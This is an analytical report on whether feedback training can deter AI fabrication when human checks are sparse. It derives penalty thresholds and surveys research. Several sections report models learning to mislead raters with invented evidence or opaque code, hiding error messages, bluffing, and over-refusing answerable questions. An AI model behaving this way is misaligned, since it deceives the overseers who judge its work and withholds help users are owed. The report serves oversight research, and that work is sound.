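# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback can deter fabricated answers under limited oversight

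## How feedback training comes to reward or discourage a made-up answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to make the model follow instructions, keep a suitable tone and avoid false statements. Truth is harder to judge than tone because a person has to know the subject or look it up, not just read the answer.

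Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a clinical trial that does not exist. The model can invent a sample size, a result and a journal, or it can reply that it cannot find the trial. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built 300 questions of this kind across law, medicine and the sciences. Each candidate was checked against four bibliographic and legal databases and excluded if there was even a partial match, so any citation a model offers in reply is false.

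The invented summary is a fabricated answer, which most of the literature calls a hallucination: a plausible but false or unsupported statement given as if it were known. The term implies no intent to deceive. The reply that the trial cannot be found is an abstention, an answer that declines to commit. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) separates inventing a reference from naming a real paper and misstating its details, but the boundary between fabrication and ordinary error is partly a convention. Naboulsi counts a wrong year as an ordinary error, but a real title attached to another work's authors as a fabrication, since the result identifies no existing work.

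Verification means checking an answer against the facts, in this case by searching the databases. An audit is a verification of some of the answers or comparisons used in training, and its result changes the reward or label. Looking up a finished model's citations is verification but not an audit, because the result doesn't affect its training.

Current systems can decline to answer such questions, at least when they can search the web. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant built around a language model, includes a test on 100 nonexistent papers with live web search. Two Qwen models correctly declined in 98% and 100% of cases, and gpt-oss-20b in 72%. A model that answers from memory has no search results to check, so whether it declines depends much more on its training.

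### From two answers to a trained model

The best-known account of the method is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The developers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning.

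The raters then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. In the example above, one pair might consist of the confident summary of the trial and the admission that the trial cannot be found.

From these pairs the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It stands in for the rater during the rest of training. The fit follows the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

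P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen by a rater. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is two points higher has 88%. Fitting uses raters' choices to estimate the rewards, so if raters choose the invented summary over the abstention 73% of the time, the best-fitting rewards put the summary one point higher.

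Only differences in score between answers matter, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. A ranking also doesn't measure how bad the losing answer was. A rater who finds a fabrication records one lost comparison, whether it is dangerous or trivial, so the gap in score between fabricating and abstaining depends on how often raters choose one over the other.

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, produces answers to fresh prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise this quantity:

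r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the supervised model from which it started. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler penalty. It charges the policy for drifting from its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. (The main InstructGPT models had a further term that mixed in ordinary pretraining text.)

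At the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of answer A against answer B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If raters favour the invented summary 52.5% of the time, the reward gap is 0.1 and the multiplier is e^5, or about 148. A model that began with 99 abstentions for every fabrication would then fabricate about three times in five. This figure is an idealisation, because real runs can stop short of the optimum and no reward model measures such small gaps reliably. It still shows that the penalty does little to preserve a model's initial tendency to abstain once the ratings favour fabrication. An equally slight preference for abstention would make fabrication rare.

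### Where a factual check could enter

Someone could check the facts at several points in this process. The rater could search for the trial before ranking the two answers. The developer could send a sample of comparisons to a specialist and correct the labels. During the last stage, a checker could look up some of the policy's answers and overrule the reward model's score. Without any of these checks, the reward depends on the rater's impression of the answer rather than its accuracy.

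The InstructGPT raters had instructions about truthfulness, but were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data. Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness above helpfulness only for the final evaluations. Most comparisons went to a single rater because of cost. Raters also marked whether answers contained hallucinations, but the reward model's loss function uses only the rankings.

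One of the paper's examples resembles the missing trial. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts", before adding that no hard evidence supported them. The authors suspect this happened because the training prompts contained too few false premises. If so, the training data had a gap that raters could not have closed by checking the answers they saw more carefully.

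*Epistemic Traps* (2026) models the problem as a policy's choice between a fluent false answer and a truthful one that may be less fluent. The reward model approves each with some probability. The paper assumes that the policy learns as if quality lay on a single scale, so if the false answer wins approval with probability θ, the policy treats the truthful answer as winning it with probability 1 − θ. Approval of the false answer then counts as evidence against the truthful one, even where the truthful one would also have scored well. The derivation does not establish that real policies learn this way.

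There is some evidence that an evaluator that doesn't check whether citations are real would reward answers for having more of them. Naboulsi trained a small preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It favoured the output of post-trained models (those fine-tuned after pretraining) over the output of base models 86% of the time, and a version of the test that held the number of citations fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity. This was a toy evaluator, not the reward model of any deployed system.

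The same study compared checkpoints saved at successive stages of training. In post-trained checkpoints, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. In the original base checkpoints, the same request lowered the share from 9% to under 1%.

This does not clearly show that RLHF teaches models to fabricate. Base checkpoints seldom cite anything, so their low fabrication rate partly reflects a failure to follow the instruction. Most of the rise also appears between the base model and the supervised stage, before any preference training. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following alone could explain the results, and that settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

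### Why a model guesses before any feedback

The tendency to guess begins before feedback training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even when every statement in its training text is true.

Their recurring example is birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a birth date. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of its text, where a person's name and the words "was born on" usually come before a date. A model that was not trained on a person's birthday still assigns probability to dates, and 364 of the 365 are wrong.

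The proof links generating text to an easier task, that of classifying a given statement as valid or erroneous. Any language model can serve as such a classifier if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. The resulting bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies at that threshold. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is small. The usual pretraining objective also keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss by a simple rescaling of its probabilities. Where nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, misclassification is high, and errors in generation have to follow.

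For arbitrary facts of this sort, the paper derives a more concrete bound. The error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, less δ and some terms that shrink as the data and the number of possible wrong answers grow. The bound builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the total probability of unseen items. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

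The result applies to base models and to an idealised kind of fact. It does not make fabrication inevitable, because a system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. Later training can reduce predictive fit in order to discourage guessing, but models often still guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer, instead of abstaining, when asked what "PGGB" stands for.

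### What InstructGPT showed

Researchers have long credited feedback training with reducing fabrication, largely because of the InstructGPT results. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarising an article, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the models trained with feedback leaned towards true but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

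These figures are from 2022, for models long since superseded, and they bear on a narrower question than the one about the missing trial. In a summarising task, the rater has the source text on the screen and can verify the summary by reading it, which is about as easy as verification gets. When an answer cites a trial from memory, the rater has no such text to check it against.

The comparison with GPT-3 also combines the effects of two stages of training. In the paper's ratings, the model trained only on written demonstrations hallucinated less than InstructGPT, so the improvement over GPT-3 cannot simply be attributed to training on human comparisons.

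The comparisons did affect how the model expressed doubt. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, and the researchers suspect this is because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters can apparently teach a model to be cautious without teaching it when caution is appropriate.

### Human feedback and automatic checks

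Several experiments in later sections use a different method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. It suits mathematics problems and quiz questions with an answer key. Developers often pair it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards.

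The plain 1-or-0 reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Researchers encourage abstention by changing these scores. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" and reports that moderate values reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Teaching abstention through human preferences is more laborious because, according to *KARL* (2026), it requires large amounts of curated data in which abstention is preferred to hallucination.

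Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in effect checks every answer. An experiment using RLVR can show whether a model learns to abstain when every fabrication is reliably checked, but not how many checks a human overseer could skip before the model no longer learns to abstain.

Whether feedback training rewards or discourages a made-up answer depends on four quantities. The audit rate, q, is the share of answers or comparisons that someone verifies. The detection rate, d, is the chance that an audit recognises a fabricated answer as false; d is low when a checker searches one database and gives the model the benefit of the doubt. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that an audit marks a true answer as false, as can happen when a real but obscure trial is missing from the database. The penalty, F, is the reward lost when an audit catches a fabrication, on a scale where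 a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0.

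## The basic calculation: when does fabricating stop paying?

An overseer who catches few fabrications can try to compensate by penalising each one more heavily. Economists know this trade-off from the study of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary economic choice: a person commits it if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With Y for the gain from the offence, f for the punishment converted into money, c for the probability of conviction and U for the offender's utility function, the expected utility is

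c · U(Y − f) + (1 − c) · U(Y)

An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average outcome, Y − c·f. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves that average unchanged. Because police and courts cost money, Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to let the chance of conviction fall close to zero and raise the punishment to match. The same reasoning is attractive in AI training, where raising the penalty only requires changing a number in the reward, while checking answers takes someone's time.

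Becker also noted that people with judicial experience widely believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this would mean that offenders like risk. He cited two studies of seven felonies in the United States, which usually found that the probability of conviction had the larger effect. Reinforcement learning aims at the highest average reward, so an ideal learner would be indifferent to risk, and a severe penalty applied rarely would deter it as well as a mild one applied often, provided the average penalty was the same.

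The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham stated the rule behind this in 1789. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty", must at least outweigh the profit of the offence, and should be no larger than its purpose requires. For habitual offences that are rarely detected, such as counterfeiting, he wanted the punishment to outweigh the profit from undetected offences too. If the authorities detect one false coin in ten, the penalty for that coin has to outweigh the profit on all ten.

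### Saunders's proposal

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, applied Bentham's rule to AI training. He was responding to a problem posed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Arbital's wiki page *Informed oversight* describes the problem as the difficulty of overseeing an agent that is maximising a reward you control, even when you are smarter than it. The overseer sees the finished work but may not know how the agent produced it.

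Christiano's example was plagiarism. An agent has to write an original analysis using a library so large that the overseer can read only a small part of it. Saunders proposed that the overseer compare the analysis with a random selection of books and penalize any copying it finds, with a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding it. Suppose the agent has copied from one of the library's 10,000 books and the overseer checks one at random. If undetected copying earns a reward of 1, the agent breaks even on average when the penalty is just under 10,000, and loses on average when it is larger. The method can work with any chance of detection, however small, if the agent knows which actions the overseer forbids and correctly understands how the reward works.

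Saunders raised an objection to his own scheme. An agent is often unsure whether its work breaks the rule, since it may not have read the whole library either. This gives it a reason to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. It may also avoid valuable work that risks accidental copying. For example, it might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many books about Shakespeare could contain the same idea. The agent still has a reason to avoid what it knows is forbidden.

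He suggested basing the penalty for each act on the probability of detecting it, which would remove the advantage of choosing an obscure one. He acknowledged that the overseer is unlikely to know this probability, and proposed using a lower estimate of it. That would still deter known violations and remove part of the distortion. For fabricated answers, the overseer would have to know, for example, how much easier it is to expose an invented journal article than an invented remark from a private conversation.

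A commenter on *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* made a more practical objection. A reinforcement learner acquires its aims from the rewards it receives, so very large punishments have to occur during training to affect what it learns. If the chance of catching a violation is below one in a billion, training will probably never include a catch, and the agent will turn out the same as if there were no penalty. The number of examples needed to estimate an action's average reward to within ε is roughly the variance of the reward divided by ε², and rare, severe penalties make that variance high.

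One participant in the same discussion replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the expected punishment without ever experiencing it. This may be true of an agent that already understands the scheme and cares about the reward. But the usual algorithms for training language models adjust the policy using rewards that its sampled answers actually received, so the original objection applies more strongly to them.

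### The threshold for one question

The same comparison applies to a single question put to a language model. The arithmetic below is original to this report.

Suppose the model's answer is right with probability p. A correct answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. A wrong answer that the overseer catches earns −F. One that escapes earns 1, because without a check a convincing fabrication looks the same to a rater as a correct answer. The chance of catching a wrong answer is the catch rate, s, which is the audit rate times the detection rate. An overseer who audits 20% of answers and recognises half of the fabrications among them has a catch rate of 10%. The expected reward for answering is then

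p + (1 − p) · [(1 − s) − s·F] = 1 − (1 − p) · s · (1 + F)

Every answer starts with a reward of 1. If it is wrong and the overseer catches it, it loses that 1 and a further F. Answering pays better than abstaining when the whole expression is above zero, that is, when p is above the confidence threshold

t = 1 − 1 / (s(1 + F))

Solving for the penalty that produces a chosen threshold gives

F = 1 / (s(1 − t)) − 1

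Any summary of the nonexistent clinical trial is false, so p is 0, and fabricating stops being worthwhile once F exceeds 1/s − 1. If the overseer catches one fabrication in ten, F must exceed 9 to outweigh the total reward of 9 from the nine that go undetected, as in Bentham's counterfeiter example.

Discouraging a guess takes a larger penalty than discouraging a certain fabrication, because some guesses are right and earn the reward even when checked. Suppose a developer wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The penalty F then has to be 3 if the overseer catches every error, and 39 if the overseer catches one in ten. The table gives the penalty for other cases. In its first row, F must be slightly larger than the number shown.

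| Aim | Every error caught | Half caught | One in ten caught | One in a hundred caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop certain fabrications only | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 1 | 3 | 19 | 199 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 3 | 7 | 39 | 399 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 9 | 19 | 99 | 999 |

If the overseer catches every error, the formula for the threshold reduces to t = F/(1 + F), where F is the penalty. This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to decide. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two training methods that use the rule. TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, which puts the threshold at 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains separate models at different penalties.

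A penalty designed for full checking can fail when checks are rare. With F = 3 and a catch rate of 10%, s(1 + F) is 0.4, and even an answer that is certain to be false has an expected reward of 0.6, so the model should always answer. At this penalty, the overseer has to catch more than a quarter of fabrications before abstaining is the better choice on any question. A catch rate of 50% raises the confidence threshold for answering to 50%. Bentham similarly argued that a punishment is wasted if it is smaller than the profit from the offence.

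The formula can also be used to quantify the commenter's worry about variance. If the developer sets F to keep the threshold at 75%, the reward for an answer that is certain to be fabricated has a variance of 16(1 − s)/s, which is 144 at a catch rate of 10% and 1,584 at 1%. Raising the penalty as the catch rate falls keeps the average reward at −3 but makes that average harder to learn, because estimating it to within 1 takes about 144 examples at a 10% catch rate and about 1,584, eleven times as many, at 1%.

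### When raters dislike abstention

Abstention does not always earn 0. Raters who put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's did, may mark down "I can't find this trial" as unhelpful. If abstention earns −a, the model has more reason to answer, and the threshold becomes

t = 1 − (1 + a) / (s(1 + F))

With a catch rate of 10% and a penalty of 39, the threshold is 75% if abstention earns 0. It falls to 62.5% if abstention earns −0.5, and restoring it to 75% would take a penalty of 59. If abstention earns −3, the threshold is zero, and the model has nothing to gain from abstaining even when it is certain to be wrong. Rating abstentions more fairly can therefore have the same effect as a much larger penalty, without additional audits.

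In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Becker's model to AI training and reached an equivalent condition for certain fabrications. They call the extra gain from a persuasive wrong answer Ω, which is 1 + a in the notation used here. Misbehaviour is no longer worthwhile when the audit probability, multiplied by the difference in reward between honest and caught behaviour, exceeds Ω. They use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, so the model does not have to reason about rewards.

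A negative reward for abstention can also be deliberate. *TIAR* (2026), which proposes a training method for abstention, compares the abstention reward with the expected value of an attempt and lowers that reward the more often the model succeeds on the question. The reward is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This discourages a model from declining questions it can answer. But raters who dislike abstention in general also penalize it on questions where it is the only honest response, like the one about the missing trial.

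### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a fixed catch rate, no false alarms, a model that knows its own chance of being right, a reward scale the developer can set freely, and a learner that maximises expected reward. Later sections test each of these assumptions.

The catch rate is fixed only if every fabrication is equally easy to catch and the overseer keeps checking at the same rate. To put numbers on Saunders's objection, suppose the penalty is 39 and the overseer catches invented citations one time in ten but invented anecdotes one time in fifty. The penalty then deters invented citations but leaves anecdotes worth inventing. An overseer who pays for each audit may also check less once fabrications become rare. False alarms matter more as the penalty grows. At a penalty of 39, wrongly penalising one true answer in a hundred lowers the expected reward for a correct answer by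 0.4.

In the formula, p is the real chance of being right, but a model can only act on the estimate its training has given it. Suppose the threshold is 75% and a model is right half the time on questions where its estimate is 90%. It will answer them and lose 1 on average each time. A larger penalty would increase the loss without correcting the estimate.

The developer can write a reward of −39 into a program that computes rewards, but a rater who ranks two answers can't specify the size of a penalty. Some algorithms also discard the size of the penalty the developer set. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined group-normalised training such as GRPO. This training discards the penalty's size when it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong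 answer gets a normalised score of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 3 or 39. Once answers become this rare, training behaves as though the penalty were 1, and the threshold moves to 50%.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested, in seven conditions, whether a one-line comparison of expected rewards predicts where training ends. In some conditions, a model judged whether a computer program was correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a reward, since no test can confirm it, while a report of a bug earned one only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. Calling a buggy program correct was therefore a bluff with a catch rate of zero, and the honest answer could compete only if its average reward was high enough. No run collapsed into bluffing when the comparison favoured the honest answer.

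One condition used the reward scheme described above on grade-school mathematics, with every answer checked. The model was right about 70% of the time before training, so the comparison puts the break-even penalty at about 2.3. Above that penalty, a model that treated all the problems alike should stop answering. In one run with a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up claiming ignorance on nearly every problem. The prediction was roughly right, but three runs are too few to locate the threshold precisely. Because every answer was checked, the runs also didn't test the effect of a low catch rate.

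The comparison was less accurate close to break-even, because a model's success rate can change during training. In other tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest answers at random, keeping their average reward at its starting level even if the model improved. Among nine matched pairs of runs that started below break-even, five of the runs with real checks first moved towards bluffing but ended mostly honest, and two ended in between, while all nine controls collapsed into bluffing. Real checks had made the models better at the honest task, in some cases quickly enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing.

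A model can also learn to refuse too often. The model that stopped answering at a penalty of 9 should still have attempted any problem on which it was more than 90% likely to be right. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradual training can drift towards refusing everything. One condition is that answering every question would lose reward on average. Another is that the decision to answer depends on a signal shared across prompts, so that penalties on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. As this happens, the average reward rises towards zero, so training appears to be working. Their proof doesn't cover ordinary language models in general, but in an experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve after ten training steps.

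## What it costs a person to verify an answer

The confidence threshold depends on the catch rate, and the catch rate depends on someone checking answers. A person who verifies a claim has to find a source, understand it and compare it with what the model wrote. This takes time, often expertise, and sometimes access to a paid database or a confidential file. For an answer that makes n separate claims, a rough estimate of the cost is

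n × (hours per claim × hourly pay + access fees)

Length raises n and obscurity raises the hours, while a specialist subject raises the hourly pay.

Checking answers against medical records involves all of these difficulties. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians checked summaries of hospital stays, some written by people and some by a language model, against the patients' notes. They labelled one claim at a time as supported, not supported or not addressed, and could search the notes for keywords. An ordinary rater would have neither the training to interpret the notes nor permission to read them.

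Auditing a citation tends to take more work when it is fabricated. A checker can confirm that a clinical trial exists by finding it once, but has to look everywhere it might be before concluding that it doesn't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases before accepting that a case or paper was fictitious. If a real paper is equally likely to be in any one of four databases, a checker who searches them in turn finds it after 2.5 searches on average, while an invented paper always takes four.

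### Prices per claim

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports the most recent price for human checking, about $7.50 for each claim in a newly written answer. These claims had no existing verdicts, so three annotators verified each one from scratch. They read the question and the full answer, inspected candidate evidence, and recorded the web address and passage behind each judgement. If the price covers all three annotators, one person's check of a claim costs about $2.50.

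*VeriTrail* (2025) paid annotators $15 to $20 an hour to check claims against a collection of articles. To avoid overloading them, it showed them only the nine or ten articles associated with each claim, but 13% of claims required the full collection.

Even short answers contain several claims. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set for detecting hallucinations, a sample of 100 answers contained 511 claims. At $7.50 a claim, verifying an answer with five claims costs about $38. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so verifying every claim at this price would cost between $150 and $340 per ranking. The price comes from a different set of answers, and a developer could use one annotator per claim, but even a third of the cost per ranking is far more than it costs to have a rater judge the answers by impression.

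A checker who finds one false claim can stop and mark the answer as containing a fabrication, but confirming that the whole answer is true means checking every claim. Checking only a few claims saves money but lowers the detection rate. If one of an answer's ten claims is invented and the checker picks two at random, the chance of picking the invented one is 20%.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a widening gap between the cost of producing work and the cost of checking it. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They suggest that early commercial uses of AI clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. Their argument is theoretical and does not settle how much of the checking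 machines can take over.

### What raters do when they run out of time

A rater who lacks the resources to verify an answer still has to judge it. The best-known study of this situation is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which model had written each answer.

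In one task, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a long passage by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people need around 15 minutes to read. The 35 raters, recruited through the freelance site Upwork, earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had an incentive to judge correctly.

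In the other task, ten university students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on inputs of their choice. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues set the training reward to accept any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. For the question-answering task they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

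Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. The table gives the figures before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

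The raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained, but the answers they were checking had changed. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model gave plausible statistics and kept its argument consistent. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but looked worse to the rater.

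The last row of the table implies that, with the general reward, raters caught 53.3% of wrong answers before training and 29.8% after it. Even if people rate every answer, a developer who wants a 75% confidence threshold needs a penalty of about 6.5 at the first rate and 12.4 at the second. A developer who measured the rate only before training and kept the penalty at 6.5 would end up with a threshold of about 55%.

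Later work has weakened the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Researchers who inspected the code found that the reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passage, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, and an automated estimate found that nearly nine in ten questions could not be settled from that excerpt. The model could do little except guess and argue well, and it could not abstain. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

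The same researchers re-ran the experiment with the general reward, using a newer model. They showed the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they withheld the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human ratings. The original team replied that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who lack the time to read it.

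The study is still informative about an extreme case of limited oversight, in which the reward comes from an evaluator that can't check anything and the model often can't know the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

### How missing evidence changes the reward

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem mathematically. It assumes an almost ideal rater, who has stable preferences and judges sensibly but sees only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the installation worked or the assistant hid a failure, and an optimistic user will reward the concealment.

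Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and let o be the part the rater sees. The rater forms a belief B(s′|o) about what might have happened and judges the result by its expected value:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over all the possible courses of events s′. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, with these expected values in place of the true ones. From unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore recovers G_obs, up to an added constant, and trains the policy to maximise how good its results look to the rater.

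In the case of the missing trial, suppose the rater values a genuine summary at 1, an abstention at 0 and an invented summary at −3. The rater can't look up the trial but thinks there is an 80% chance that it exists and the summary is accurate. The summary then has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the rater prefers it to the abstention even though it is false. The rater prefers an invented summary whenever their confidence in it is above F/(1 + F), where F is the penalty they attach to a falsehood. This is Chow's rule again, with the rater's confidence in place of the model's. Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 raises the threshold from 75% to 90%, so a stricter rater who can't verify answers still rewards fabrications, but only the more convincing ones.

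Lang and colleagues describe two kinds of error a rater can make. The overestimation error is how much better a result looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much worse it looks. Apparent value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The policy that looks best has at least as much apparent value as the truly best policy, and no more true value. Unless the two policies are equal on both measures, the gap between apparent and true value is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, which means the rater overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both.

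Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. The second becomes a failure, which they call overjustification, when the policy gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by padding a correct answer with needless references so that the rater will trust it. They prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF's optimal policy shows at least one of these failures if it is worse than the truly best policy. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater and does not require the model to intend it.

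The theorem doesn't specify how large the loss will be. It also assumes that the rater judges each result without knowing how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would give accurate feedback even without seeing anything. A real rater can't know this much, but partial knowledge may help a little. If earlier audits showed that a model had invented most of its citations to obscure trials, telling raters so would lower their confidence in the next such citation without anyone having to look it up.

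Lang and colleagues also considered correcting for the rater's limited view during training. If the developer knows what raters believe when they see each observation, the raters' choices are sometimes enough to determine their true values completely. In other cases, several sets of values fit the same choices, and picking the wrong set can lead to arbitrarily large losses. A rater who finds real and invented trials equally believable rates them the same, so the developer can't use those ratings to tell them apart.

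### Hallucinations that are hard to spot

People can miss an error even when they can see the evidence. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images or answer questions about them, where the rater can see the image. They built a dataset called ITHV by asking 65 volunteers to judge whether statements matched images. Five people judged each item, with a limit of 20 seconds.

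The researchers classed a false statement as an obvious hallucination if at least four of the five volunteers judged it correctly. They classed it as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took longer than 12 seconds. The dataset contains 1,114 obvious hallucinations, 715 elusive ones and 899 examples with no hallucination. The share of volunteers who spot a false statement can vary widely even for the same image. In a picture of a boy and a goose, every volunteer rejected a claim about a toy gun that wasn't there, but only 40% rejected a claim that the boy's pacifier was a blue sweet. For another image, 80% noticed that the sky was not cloudless, but 20% rejected a claim that a boat was made of wood.

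Pang and colleagues first trained models with DAPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and rewarded only correctness. They then built a variant, DAPO-V, that penalises errors more heavily on questions people find hard to check. In this variant a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns

−(λ/p) · (1 − a)

Here a is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, p is the share of training questions that have such ratings, and λ is a multiplier that changes during training. The developer sets a limit on the average error rate, weighted by difficulty, and λ rises when the model exceeds this limit and falls when it is within it. When λ/p is at its starting value of 0.5, an error that one volunteer in five would spot earns −0.4, while an error everyone would spot earns 0.

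The formula resembles Saunders's detection-based penalty, but its extra penalty is meant to direct the model's learning towards errors that people would later miss. There are few missed errors to make up for in training, because a program compares every answer with a reference answer and catches close to 100% of errors. To keep the weighting, Pang and colleagues had to stop dividing rewards by their spread within each group, a step that Che and colleagues found discards a penalty's size.

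Three models trained with DAPO-V answered 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points more of the elusive questions correctly than when trained on correctness alone, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher. Most of the gain came from the difficulty weighting. Removing it while keeping the change to the group scores lowered accuracy on the elusive questions by 7.4 to 11.9 points. A simpler method with a fixed weight matched or beat DAPO-V's overall accuracy on two of the models, but was less accurate on the elusive questions.

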